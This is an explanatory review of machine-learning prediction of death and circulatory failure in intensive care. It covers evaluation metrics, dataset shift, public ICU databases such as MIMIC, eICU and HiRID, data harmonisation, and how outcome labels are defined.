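# Machine-learning prediction of death and circulatory failure in intensive care: data, testing and safety at the bedside

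## What these models predict and how they are scored

Some machine-learning models for intensive care use a patient's hospital data to estimate the probability that the patient will die. Others estimate the probability that the patient's circulation will fail within the next few hours. Developers train both kinds on the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known, and the models learn which combinations of measurements tended to precede death or circulatory failure. Doctors have used simpler point scores for some of these predictions since the early 1980s.

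An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It has more intensive nursing than an ordinary ward, continuous monitoring, and machines that take over part of an organ's work, such as ventilators for the lungs. *Global Critical Care* describes the three levels into which the World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine sorts ICUs. A level 1 unit offers oxygen, noninvasive monitoring and closer nursing. A level 2 unit adds invasive monitoring and short-term basic life support, and a level 3 unit offers the full range of monitoring and life support. A model that needs continuous pressure readings from inside an artery would therefore be of little use in a level 1 unit.

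Most ICU patients survive. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 3.34 million patient records from 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, and 8.1% of the patients died in the unit.

### Measuring the circulation

ICU data arrive at different rates. The bedside monitor records heart rate and blood pressure continuously, nurses note urine output and alertness at intervals, and the laboratory returns blood results a few times a day. The most important measures of circulation here are blood pressure, lactate and the dose of any drug used to support blood pressure.

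Shock is a state in which the circulation no longer supplies the tissues with the oxygen they need. It kills between 20% and 50% of patients in the short term, according to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's current guidance, *ESICM guidelines on circulatory shock and hemodynamic monitoring 2025* (Monnet, Messina and colleagues, 2025).

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The review *Vasopressor Therapy* gives the relation behind it:

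arterial pressure = cardiac output × vascular tone

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, and vascular tone is the tightness of the vessels. Pressure can therefore fall because the heart pumps too little, as after heavy bleeding, or because the vessels slacken, as in sepsis, where the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. A normal pressure can mislead because vessels can tighten and hold it up while blood flow drops. For this reason, Monnet and colleagues do not require low pressure for a diagnosis of shock. Illness and death become more frequent below a MAP of about 65 mmHg, though how much more depends on whether the patient also shows signs of poor blood flow to the tissues.

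Lactate gives some of the information that blood pressure does not. According to the Merck Manuals, cells that get too little oxygen switch to metabolism that doesn't need it, and blood lactate rises. The upper limit of normal is 2 mmol/l, and even small increases above it are associated with higher mortality. But lactate can also rise for reasons other than lack of oxygen, and it changes slowly once treatment has begun. Measuring it takes a blood sample, so the latest value in the record may be hours old.

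Vasopressors, chiefly norepinephrine, are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. A patient with a MAP of 70 mmHg on a large dose of norepinephrine is far sicker than one with the same MAP on no drug. Researchers therefore usually define circulatory failure as raised lactate plus either a low MAP or treatment with drugs that support the circulation.

However, the drug dose also depends on the MAP that doctors are aiming for. Monnet and colleagues advise an initial MAP of 65–70 mmHg in septic shock, 50–60 mmHg in injured patients who are still bleeding heavily, and at least 80 mmHg after a severe brain injury. A MAP of 58 mmHg is therefore on target for a patient who is still bleeding heavily but dangerously low for one with septic shock or a severe brain injury.

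### The scores that came first

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which dates from 1981, and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) estimate the chance that a patient will die in hospital. Each combines measurements from around the time of admission with chronic illnesses and the reason for admission, and an equation turns the total into a probability. SAPS uses data from the first hour and APACHE from the first 24 hours. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* describes APACHE as more complicated and more accurate. But a day's measurements reflect the care the patient received as well as the illness the patient arrived with. Developers built the latest version, APACHE IV, using data from 100,000 patients in 104 units in the United States, according to *E-CatBoost*, a paper on a newer machine-learning model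 for the same task.

These scores are often used to assess units rather than individual patients. A unit that admits sicker patients will have more deaths however good its care, so managers divide the number of actual deaths by the number the score predicted. If 80 patients die when the score predicted 100 deaths, the ratio is 0.8. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* describes a scheme by Rothen and colleagues that pairs this ratio, based on SAPS 3, with a similar one for the resources a unit uses, and sorts units into four groups from "most efficient" to "least efficient".

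The designers of SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), who met in 1994, wanted to describe how organs fail over time rather than predict outcome, according to the review *The SOFA score*. Staff give each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of up to 24, and can repeat the scoring daily. In SOFA-2, the 2025 revision by Ranzani and colleagues, a patient with a MAP of at least 70 mmHg and no supporting drugs gets 0 points for the circulation, and one with a lower MAP and no drugs gets 1. A total dose of norepinephrine and epinephrine of up to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute adds up to 2 points, a dose above 0.2 and up to 0.4 gets 3, and a higher dose gets 4. Adding another drug to a low dose also brings the score to 3.

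SOFA tracks mortality, and each extra point in SOFA-2 multiplied the odds of dying in the ICU by about 1.38. But where the data conflicted with the expert panel's view of organ failure, the protocol prioritized describing organ failure faithfully over improving prediction. A machine-learning model that predicts death better than SOFA has therefore outperformed a score that was not designed for that purpose.

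### Predicting death and warning of collapse

A mortality model estimates a patient's risk of death once, often from the first day's data, or updates the estimate during the stay. Doctors and families use the estimate to weigh a prognosis, and managers use it to compare units and plan beds, none of which requires action within minutes.

An alarm for circulatory failure runs around the clock on every patient, and after each warning someone must go to the bedside and decide whether to give fluid, start a drug or look for a bleed. Its prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead it predicts, is measured in hours. If the horizon is too short, staff have no time to prevent anything. False warnings do more harm here than in a comparison of hospitals, where errors on single patients can partly cancel out. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten leads to nine wasted visits for each useful one, and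 staff who make enough of those visits stop responding quickly. Successful prevention also complicates scoring, because if staff respond to a warning and the patient's blood pressure holds, the record shows a warning with no event after it, which a simple count will treat as a false alarm.

Hyland and colleagues (2020) introduced the alarm system circEWS in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit using machine learning*. They objected that predicting death matters little for treatment once a patient is in the ICU. Patients are there because staff already think the danger is serious, and a doctor cannot tell from a 40% risk of death which organ will fail next or which drug to change.

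The objection doesn't apply to benchmarking, which doesn't involve choosing a treatment. Decisions to limit life support are a harder case, because the risk of death bears directly on them. *Reduced physical functional performance before hospitalization predicts life support limitations and mortality* argues that doctors need estimates of outcome because some patients have little chance of surviving with an acceptable quality of life, and withholding or withdrawing their treatment may be right. But *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, a 2018 paper on predicting death early enough to plan care, points out that ICU scores are of limited use for finding patients while they can still discuss their goals and values. Also, if a high predicted risk leads staff to withdraw support, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction even though the prediction contributed to it.

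So Hyland and colleagues' claim seems to hold for most bedside treatment, but not for everything a hospital does with a mortality estimate. Researchers have still worked mostly on predicting death. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration from routine ICU data. Of these, 329 predicted short-term death and 25 predicted circulatory failure. Part of the gap probably arises because hospitals record deaths reliably, whereas researchers have to infer complications such as sepsis or circulatory failure from other entries.

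### Counting right and wrong warnings

Suppose a model makes predictions at 1,000 time points, 31 of which precede circulatory failure. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of those 31 at which the model gives a warning. Specificity is the share of the other 969 at which it gives no warning. With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 93%, the model warns correctly about 28 times and falsely about 68 times. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, here 28 out of 96, or 29%.

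Now move the same model to a hospital where only 18 time points in 1,000 precede an event.

| | 31 events per 1,000 | 18 events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings (90% of events) | 27.9 | 16.2 |
| Missed events | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| False warnings (7% of the rest) | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Precision | 29% | 19% |

Recall and specificity have not moved, yet staff now answer more than four false warnings for each true one, where before they answered fewer than two and a half. With π for the frequency of the event, the general formula is:

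precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

When π is small the false warnings dominate, because even a low error rate applies to nearly all the time points. To bring precision up to 50% in the first hospital without losing recall, specificity would have to rise from 93% to about 97%. (These are counts of time points. Several may precede the same collapse, so a count of events caught can look quite different.)

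All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the model gives a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also produces more false warnings. Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-warning rate as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen time point with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the first hospital there are 31 × 969 = 30,039 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the model ranks about 28,500 of them correctly. For mortality, each pair consists of a patient who died and one who survived. First-day SOFA-2 scores have an AUROC of 0.79 for death in the ICU, against 0.77 for the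 old SOFA. Ranzani and colleagues also report 0.87 for the average score across the stay, but that average can include the days just before death, so the 0.87 does not measure how well the score forecasts death.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Its baseline, the score of a model that guesses at random, equals the frequency of the event, which is about 0.031 in the first hospital and 0.018 in the second. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore nearly ten times the baseline in the first hospital and nearly seventeen times in the second, so the figure means little without the event frequency.

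AUROC depends only on how events rank against non-events, so it would be identical in the two columns of the table. This makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false warnings ward staff will have to answer. In the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 84 studies tested a model at a new hospital. Of these, 82 reported AUROC and only 45 reported precision. Neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

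### Dataset shift

The drop from 29% to 19% is a simple case of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Here, x denotes the inputs, such as MAP, lactate and drug doses, and y denotes the outcome, which is 1 if the event follows and 0 if it does not.

A change in P(x) means the mix of inputs differs, usually because the patients differ. In the records that Ranzani and colleagues pooled, planned surgery accounted for 56% of admissions in the Japanese registry and 3% in the French one. A change in P(y) means the outcome becomes more or less frequent. In the Japanese registry, 4.0% of patients died in the ICU, compared with 20.5% in the French one.

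These changes often occur together, and their effect on recall depends on which one causes the other. The worked example assumed that events became rarer but that the distribution of scores stayed the same, both for time points before an event and for all other time points, so recall and specificity did not change. If a hospital instead admits milder cases, and the risk for any given set of measurements stays the same, events also become rarer, but recall tends to fall because a larger share of the remaining events occurs in patients with low scores.

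The model has learned P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and a new treatment policy can change that probability. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest an initial MAP of 60–65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over with septic shock, lower than the 65–70 mmHg that Monnet and colleagues advise for septic shock in general. For a 70-year-old with raised lactate and a MAP of 62, one unit may start a vasopressor while another waits. If the event definition counts a MAP below 60 or any vasopressor, identical measurements lead to an event in the first unit but not in the second. Detecting this kind of change requires comparing predictions with later outcomes, because monitoring the inputs will not reveal it.

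Hospitals also differ in what they measure and record. In the main analysis by Ranzani and colleagues, which scored missing values as normal, 9.5% of patients with a total score died, compared with 19.3% of patients whose records had every component. Some of that gap may come from which hospitals keep complete records, but staff also order more tests for patients who worry them, so the presence of a lactate result is informative whatever its value. A model can learn to rely on that habit and then fail in a unit that tests everyone. Missing drug records are more dangerous. In eICU, a large US research database, the same team had to leave 28% of patients out of some analyses because their hospitals did not report vasopressors or similar drugs. If a model treats such a gap as "no drug given", a patient whose MAP of 70 mmHg depends on high-dose norepinephrine looks like one with a healthy circulation.

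## Choosing the patient data

eICU's missing drug records are one of many differences among the few intensive care databases open to outside researchers. Whoever picks a database also takes on its hospitals, its years and its recording habits, and a model will pick up all of them. Most of the databases are on PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical data that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology help run.

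### The databases

The best-known intensive care database is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third edition covers more than 40,000 patients from 2001 to 2012, with about one reading of each vital sign per hour, according to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. The latest release of that edition is version 1.4, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* by Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016). In 2008, the hospital's ICUs changed their charting software from CareVue to MetaVision. The two programs use different codes for the same measurement, so a researcher who looks up only the newer code for heart rate will find none of the older readings. They also store drug infusions differently, and models trained on CareVue records have lost accuracy on MetaVision records.

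MIMIC-IV begins in 2008 and so avoids the change. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*) has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people, up to 2022. Linked state death records raised the number of ICU patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844 and let researchers study deaths up to a year after discharge. Researchers should report which version they used, because the codes for some laboratory tests changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0. A program written for 2.2 could have missed those tests in 3.0, but version 3.1 restored the codes.

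eICU comes from a Philips telehealth programme in which remote staff support the team at the bedside. It has more than 200,000 stays from 335 units in 208 US hospitals, all from 2014 and 2015, as Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) report in *eICU Collaborative Research Database*. Each type of data reaches the archive through its own software link, and where a unit has no link for laboratory results, the database has none, even though staff ran the tests. Philips' *eICU Research Institute* page announces a second dataset, released in 2023, with patients from 2020 and 2021.

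Hyland and colleagues developed their circEWS alarm using the HiRID database. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) covers almost 34,000 admissions to a 60-bed department in Bern between January 2008 and June 2016. The database has 681 variables, with most bedside monitoring values recorded every two minutes.

AmsterdamUMCdb began with about 23,000 admissions from 2003 to 2016. The newest edition, Van Gogh 2026.01, has 78,000 admissions up to 2023, according to Elbers (2026), in *AmsterdamUMCdb*. Its makers first opened it to participants in a data-analysis event in early 2026 and planned the final release for that year.

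Salzburg's SICdb has one value a minute, twice HiRID's rate, for more than 27,000 admissions. But it covers only 41 of the hospital's 58 intensive and intermediate care beds (Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues, 2024, *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database*). The missing beds held many of the internal medicine patients, so surgical patients are overrepresented and mortality is low.

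The main new database of 2026 is MIMIC-BR, from Einstein Hospital Israelita in Brazil. *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) describes 30,599 adults, each with at least one ICU admission. In the first version, released in May, the table of deaths has 46 rows, equal to 0.15% of the patients. The figure was 8.1% in the records that Ranzani and colleagues pooled, so most of the deaths are almost certainly missing. The first version also has 1.34 million laboratory results and vital signs, or about 44 per patient, far too few for an alarm that runs around the clock. PhysioNet lists an August update to MIMIC-BR and an early version of a database from Northwestern in the United States.

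| Database | Country | Years | Size | Vital signs | Latest version | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | United States | 2001–2012 | over 40,000 patients | about hourly | 1.4 (2016) | course and signed agreement |
| MIMIC-IV | United States | 2008–2022 | 94,458 stays | about hourly | 3.1 (2024) | course and signed agreement |
| eICU | United States | 2014–2015 | over 200,000 stays | every 5 minutes | 2.0 (2019) | course and signed agreement |
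| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 stays | every 2 minutes | 1.1.1 (2021) | the same, plus approval of the project |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Netherlands | 2003–2023 | 78,000 stays | up to once a minute | Van Gogh 2026.01 | course and an ICU doctor's signature |
| SICdb | Austria | 2013–2021 | over 27,000 stays | every minute | 1.0.8 (2024) | the same as HiRID |
| MIMIC-BR | Brazil | three years between 2015 and 2025 | 30,599 patients | sparse | 1.0.1 (2026) | the same as HiRID |

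The course in the table covers research ethics or data handling. Where a project needs approval, the hospital's own researchers review the question that the applicant wants to study. These hurdles are part of the privacy protection. Elbers writes the risk that someone identifies a patient as a product:

P(re-identification) = P(access) × P(intention) × P(re-identification from public information)

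Screening applicants lowers the first two factors, so a hospital can release more detail than it could post openly. The terms of access also restrict what people do with the data afterwards. The PhysioNet agreement for HiRID permits only scientific research, and Johnson and colleagues ask users to treat even a model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it under the same agreement as the data. A company that hopes to sell its model should check whether the terms allow this before training it. Anyone who only wants to see what such data look like can download a small open sample, *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo* by Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2021).

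### From the bedside to a database row

When a patient has a catheter in an artery, a sensor turns the pressure into a continuous wave, and the monitor calculates a mean arterial pressure (MAP) from it every few seconds. The charting software copies one of those values at set intervals, or a nurse confirms one about once an hour. The database then stores that value in a row with the patient number, the time and a code for the variable. The wave and the values between the copied ones are usually not kept. If the MAP falls to 50 mmHg for twenty minutes between two hourly entries, the patient appears stable in the record.

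Researchers often thin the data again. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) kept only the last value in each five-minute step. In a study of mortality prediction, *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) kept one eICU value per hour from each source so that the counts would match MIMIC-IV's hourly charting.

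Some stored values are artefacts. When a nurse draws blood through the arterial line, or the patient rolls onto the tubing, the monitor shows a false pressure and the software may record it. Yèche and colleagues delete physiologically impossible values, but a false MAP of 45 mmHg passes this filter because real patients can have that pressure. The limits can differ even within one study. Uddin and colleagues accepted heart rates down to 0 in eICU but only down to 10 in MIMIC-IV, and a recorded zero may mean a cardiac arrest or a loose electrode. The MIMIC-IV team deliberately did not clean the data, so each user has to decide which values to remove.

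The recorded times can also mislead. A nurse who is busy with a collapsing patient may chart the pressures and drug changes an hour later and round the times. For laboratory tests, MIMIC-IV has one time for taking the sample and another for the result, as Liao, Guleria and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-IV-Ext-CLIF*. Suppose staff draw blood at 10:00 and a lactate of 4 mmol/l comes back at 10:40. If a researcher files the result under 10:00 and asks the model for a prediction at 10:15, the model uses a result that nobody at the bedside had yet. Using information that would not be available when the prediction is made is called leakage, and it makes a model look better than it is.

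The HiRID and MIMIC-BR teams removed free text from their datasets, and MIMIC-IV's notes are in a separate dataset. A doctor's remark that a low blood pressure is intentional, or that the family has agreed to stop treatment, may therefore be missing from the data even though it explains what happened next. The HiRID team also converted old measurements to the latest units, because outdated units would have helped identify the year of admission.

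### What shifted dates allow

To protect privacy, the MIMIC-IV team shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. All of one patient's dates move by the same amount, so two lactate tests four hours apart stay four hours apart. But two patients with admissions dated 2130 may really have been in hospital a decade apart. As a rough guide to the real date, the database gives each patient one shifted "anchor" year and the real three-year period it corresponds to: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 or 2020–2022.

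The year groups allow a coarse test across time. Uddin and colleagues developed their model on 20,247 stays from the groups covering 2008 to 2016, then tested it on 6,142 from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. The groups are too wide to show whether a model deteriorated in a particular month, or to separate the first wave of COVID-19 from the end of 2022. Researchers also cannot simulate retraining the model every quarter or work out how full the unit was on a given night, because patients who were there at the same time now have unrelated dates.

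A patient's later stays may also fall outside the patient's assigned year group. If the anchor year is 2158 and the group is 2011–2013, a stay in 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015, possibly in the next group. Uddin and colleagues used only each patient's first ICU stay, so no patient appears in both the training and the test data. A researcher who uses every stay has to keep all of a patient's stays in the same set.

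HiRID's shifted dates preserve the season, weekday and time of day, but not the year. Yèche and colleagues therefore split the patients at random, although they considered a split by time more relevant to clinical practice. Hyland and colleagues had the original dates and split by time, but other researchers cannot repeat that test on the public data. HiRID also assigns a new patient number to each admission, so a random split can put a person's first admission in the training data and the second in the test data without anyone noticing. SICdb keeps the real year of admission, so it is the better European choice for testing year by year.

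### Putting hospitals on common terms

A model built on one database cannot run on another until someone has matched the variables, a task called harmonisation. For each concept, such as lactate, a researcher lists the codes each hospital uses, the units and any conversion. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, and 18 mg/dl equals 2 mmol/l. Without the conversion, that result would be read as 18 mmol/l, and a healthy patient would look close to death. Unit labels can also be wrong. In eICU, Uddin and colleagues found results for one blood test, C-reactive protein, recorded in two units that differ tenfold but labelled as the same unit.

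Several groups have published their matching work so that others need not repeat it. The eth-mds group maintains ricu, an R package that covers MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb. A user requests a concept by name and gets a table in the same format from each database. To add a hospital, the user writes one file that describes its tables and another that maps its codes, as in the group's example, *aumc*. Yet Another ICU Benchmark, by van de Water and colleagues, builds on ricu's concepts and adds ready-made patient selections, outcomes and models so that different teams can produce comparable results. Both tools use hourly steps by default, which loses most of the benefit of HiRID's finer time resolution. Pooling databases can also lose detail. The reprodICU project combines almost 350,000 patients but has 136 variables, while HiRID alone has 681.

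The Common Longitudinal ICU data Format (CLIF), which a US consortium introduced in *A common longitudinal intensive care unit data format (CLIF)* (2025), suits hospitals that cannot release their records. Each hospital converts its own data, runs shared code on them, and shares only the results. Liao and colleagues converted MIMIC-IV to the format so that outsiders can write code that will also run at the consortium's hospitals. Doctors and data scientists reviewed the candidate items and marked most of them as ready to map, in need of a unit conversion, without a counterpart, or uncertain. The converted tables keep the hospital's original names beside the common ones, so a user can trace a suspicious value. Some gaps remained, such as the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test, which MIMIC-IV does not record. The team filled that column with the time of the sample, so the converted data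 show no delay between order and sample.

Drug records are even harder to use. Liao and colleagues had to infer how a drug was given, using several other fields and sometimes the drug itself. Uddin and colleagues judged it impossible to harmonise medication data between MIMIC-IV and eICU, so they left it out. The omission probably did little harm, since drugs had added no detectable accuracy to their earlier mortality model. Developers of circulatory-failure alarms can't leave out drug data, because the definition of circulatory failure usually includes vasopressors.

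Doses cause the most trouble. An infusion pump runs in millilitres per hour, whereas SOFA-2 and most research use micrograms per kilogram per minute:

dose = pump rate × concentration ÷ (60 × body weight)

Some eICU entries give norepinephrine in millilitres per hour, and nobody can recover the dose where the concentration is missing. For an 80 kg patient, 5 ml/h at 80 micrograms per millilitre is a dose of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If the hospital mixes the drug four times as strong, the same pump rate gives 0.33, and the patient's SOFA-2 score for the circulation rises from 2 to 3. Hospitals also differ in whether they state the weight of pure norepinephrine or of the salt in the vial, which weighs about twice as much. The rounding of body weight to steps of 5 kg in HiRID and SICdb matters little by comparison. A yes-or-no variable for "vasopressor running" is much more reliable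 than a dose after mapping between databases, except in hospitals that sent no drug records.

### Matching the data to the task

HiRID is the obvious dataset to start with for an alarm that gives a few hours' warning, because it shows short falls in blood pressure and its drug records come from a single department. The alarm can then be tested on SICdb, which has minute-by-minute data from a second hospital. HiRID's drawback is that its last patients left in 2016, and doctors have since changed some of their blood pressure targets.

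eICU is the best choice for finding out how much a model's accuracy varies between hospitals, since a researcher can train on some of the 208 and test on the others. For mortality prediction from the first day or two, hourly readings are usually enough, and MIMIC has the advantage that so many published models used it. That popularity has a price. When hundreds of teams try models on the same patients, some of the best scores will be luck. The MIMIC-IV team has held back 15,748 patients as an internal test set, which could expose such results if outside models ever run on it.

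A hospital that plans to use a model needs its own records, whatever data the model was trained on. Local records contain real dates, local drug concentrations and the codes that the live system will send. But a single unit may record few deaths. At the pooled mortality of 8.1%, a unit with 500 admissions a year would have about 40 deaths a year, or roughly 120 in three years. That is a small number for training a complex model but enough for a first check of one built elsewhere.

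Many patients appear in none of these databases. Elbers lists ICU data projects in the United States, Europe, Brazil and South Korea, and none in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. The single-hospital databases come mostly from large teaching hospitals with continuous monitoring, and even eICU's smaller hospitals could pay for a telehealth service. MIMIC-IV has had no newborns since version 2.0, and HiRID and MIMIC-BR cover adults only. MIMIC-IV also records the age of everyone over 89 as 91, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a model works as well at 98 as at 90.

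## Turning intensive care records into a prediction problem

Researchers have to define circulatory failure from the lactate, blood pressure and drug entries, because none of these databases records when a patient's circulation failed. They also decide which patients to include, when the model makes its predictions, how far ahead it predicts and which data it can use as input. Two teams that make different choices with the same records are working on different prediction problems, so nobody can compare their scores directly.

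### Which patients, and at what moments

An inclusion rule should use only what staff know when the model makes its prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients* (Aguiló Piña, Subirats and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-IV records to predict shock from the first six hours of data, but included only patients who stayed at least eight hours. This excludes anyone who died in the seventh hour, although a model running at hour six would have had to score them. The team acknowledges that the rule may leave out some of the sickest patients.

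A minimum stay matters even more for predicting death. In their HiRID benchmark, Yèche and colleagues predict mortality once, 24 hours after admission, and leave shorter stays unlabelled. Only 44% of stays last that long. About 1,250 of those patients died in the unit, out of 2,062 deaths recorded in the database. The task therefore excludes roughly 800 deaths, or two in five, and a good score on it doesn't show how well a model predicts death on the first day.

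An alarm makes predictions at regular intervals, every five minutes in the HiRID benchmark and every hour in many other studies. Yèche and colleagues skip any time point with no heart rate recorded in the surrounding 15 minutes, because the patient is probably off the monitor. They also exclude time points when the patient is already in circulatory failure, since a warning would come too late, and they label only the first seven days of a stay.

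### Death in hospital or death within a day

*On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues, 2023) compares models on the two standard tasks for predicting death in MIMIC-III. The mortality task uses the first 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The decompensation task predicts, every hour throughout the stay, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours.

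A patient who dies at the end of day 10 supplies one positive label in the mortality task and about 240 labels in the decompensation task, of which only the last 24 are positive. The mortality model makes its prediction on day 2, eight days before the death, when the infection that eventually kills the patient may not have started. Decompensation is easier to predict in the final hours, but by then staff can often see that the patient is dying. Some of these patients die because staff have withdrawn life support, so the model partly predicts a decision that doctors have already made.

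The choice also changes how rare the event is. Suppose 100 patients each stay four days and eight die at the end. With one prediction per patient, 8% of labels are positive. With hourly predictions of death within 24 hours, 192 of 9,600 labels are positive, or 2%, so the AUPRC baseline is a quarter as high. Hourly predictions also give more weight to patients with long stays, because a 30-day stay supplies ten times as many labels as a 3-day stay.

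A single early prediction is enough for comparing units or planning beds. Hourly predictions make more sense for a model that should react when a patient gets worse. Either way, researchers have to state where a death must occur to count. The HiRID label covers only deaths in the ICU, so a patient who moves to an ordinary ward for end-of-life care and dies there counts as a survivor.

### Defining circulatory failure

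For circEWS, Hyland and colleagues defined circulatory failure as a lactate of at least 2 mmol/l together with either a MAP of 65 mmHg or less or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. The benchmark by Yèche and colleagues uses the same definition, except that lactate must be above 2 and MAP below 65. It counts any dose of seven drugs, including dobutamine and milrinone, which mainly strengthen the heartbeat. The definition therefore treats a patient who would collapse without norepinephrine the same as one whose doctor continued a small dose as a precaution.

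A single low reading may be an artefact or a brief dip, so Yèche and colleagues look at a two-hour window centred on each time point. They count the patient as in failure if the lactate condition and the pressure-or-drug condition each hold for at least two thirds of the window. The two conditions need not hold at all the same times, but they must overlap for at least a third of the window, or 40 minutes.

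Centring the window can date the start of failure after the pressure has already dropped. If lactate is already high and the MAP falls below 65 at 10:00 and stays there, failure is recorded as starting at 10:20, because the window centred on 10:20 is the first to contain 80 minutes of low pressure. From 10:00 to 10:20 the patient counts as "not yet in failure", so a model that only detects the existing low pressure gets credit for a prediction. The 10:20 state also can't be computed until 11:20, because half the window is in the future. A live system therefore needs another rule for deciding whether a patient is already in failure, and its developers should test the system with that rule.

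### How far ahead

Hyland and colleagues predicted circulatory failure within eight hours, and Yèche and colleagues within twelve. A longer horizon labels more time points as positive and counts earlier warnings as correct, but a warning about any time in the next twelve hours gives staff less reason to act now. The right horizon also depends on the organ. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine databases, used eight hours for circulatory failure but 48 for acute kidney injury, because kidneys deteriorate more slowly.

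The timing of real events limits how early a model can warn of them. In the HiRID benchmark, about a quarter of admissions include at least one circulatory failure. Among these, half of the first failures begin within 1.9 hours of admission and three quarters within 7.3 hours. A full eight hours' warning of the first failure is therefore impossible for more than three quarters of affected patients, because they were not yet in the unit eight hours beforehand. Episodes also recur. The median episode lasts 2.9 hours, and the median gap between two episodes is 3.3 hours. The benchmark labels every time point in a gap that short as positive. These time points are probably easy to predict, since the patient has only just recovered, so researchers should report results for first failures separately.

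### When nobody has measured lactate

If a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg and the last lactate measurement is ten hours old, we can't tell from the record whether the patient is in circulatory failure. In the HiRID data of Hyland and colleagues, 36.5% of time points were ambiguous because there was no recent lactate measurement.

Yèche and colleagues carry the last lactate forward until the next one arrives, so an old normal result keeps counting as normal. Londschien and colleagues are stricter and record stability only where staff measured both a normal lactate and a normal pressure. They record a failure where lactate is high and the pressure is low or under treatment. They label a time point positive if the patient was not already in failure and a recorded failure follows within the horizon, and negative if no failure follows but a recorded stable state does. If neither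 follows, the time point has no label.

The table below applies simplified versions of both rules to an invented stay, with hourly steps, no two-hour window and a four-hour horizon to keep the table short. Under the stricter rule, a lactate measurement counts only in the hour it was taken. The patient leaves the unit at hour 16.

| Hour | Lactate | MAP | Vasopressor | Label if the last lactate carries forward | Label if lactate must be measured |
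|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 78 | no | negative | negative |
| 1 | | 77 | no | negative | negative |
| 2 | 1.5 | 76 | no | negative | ambiguous |
| 3 | | 73 | no | negative | ambiguous |
| 4 | | 71 | no | positive | positive |
| 5 | | 68 | no | positive | positive |
| 6 | | 61 | no | positive | positive |
| 7 | | 60 | no | positive | positive |
| 8 | 3.8 | 58 | no | excluded | excluded |
| 9 | | 66 | yes | excluded | excluded |
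| 10 | | 68 | yes | excluded | excluded |
| 11 | 3.0 | 70 | yes | excluded | excluded |
| 12 | | 72 | yes | excluded | negative |
| 13 | | 74 | no | negative | negative |
| 14 | | 75 | no | negative | negative |
| 15 | 1.6 | 76 | no | negative | ambiguous |

At hours 2 and 3, the stricter rule gives no label because nobody measured lactate in the following four hours. At hour 12, the label is negative even though the patient is still on a vasopressor and the latest lactate was 3.0, because the next measured state, at hour 15, is normal. A model trained on such labels may learn that some patients on vasopressors are safe, which is true of patients who are recovering but not of those who are getting worse.

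At hours 6 and 7, the pressure has already fallen and the lactate has probably begun to rise, but both rules start the failure at hour 8 because no one drew blood until then. A warning at hour 7 therefore counts as a successful forecast even if the failure had already begun. A researcher could treat each lactate measurement as valid for only four hours, which would make hour 7 ambiguous but reduce the number of labels.

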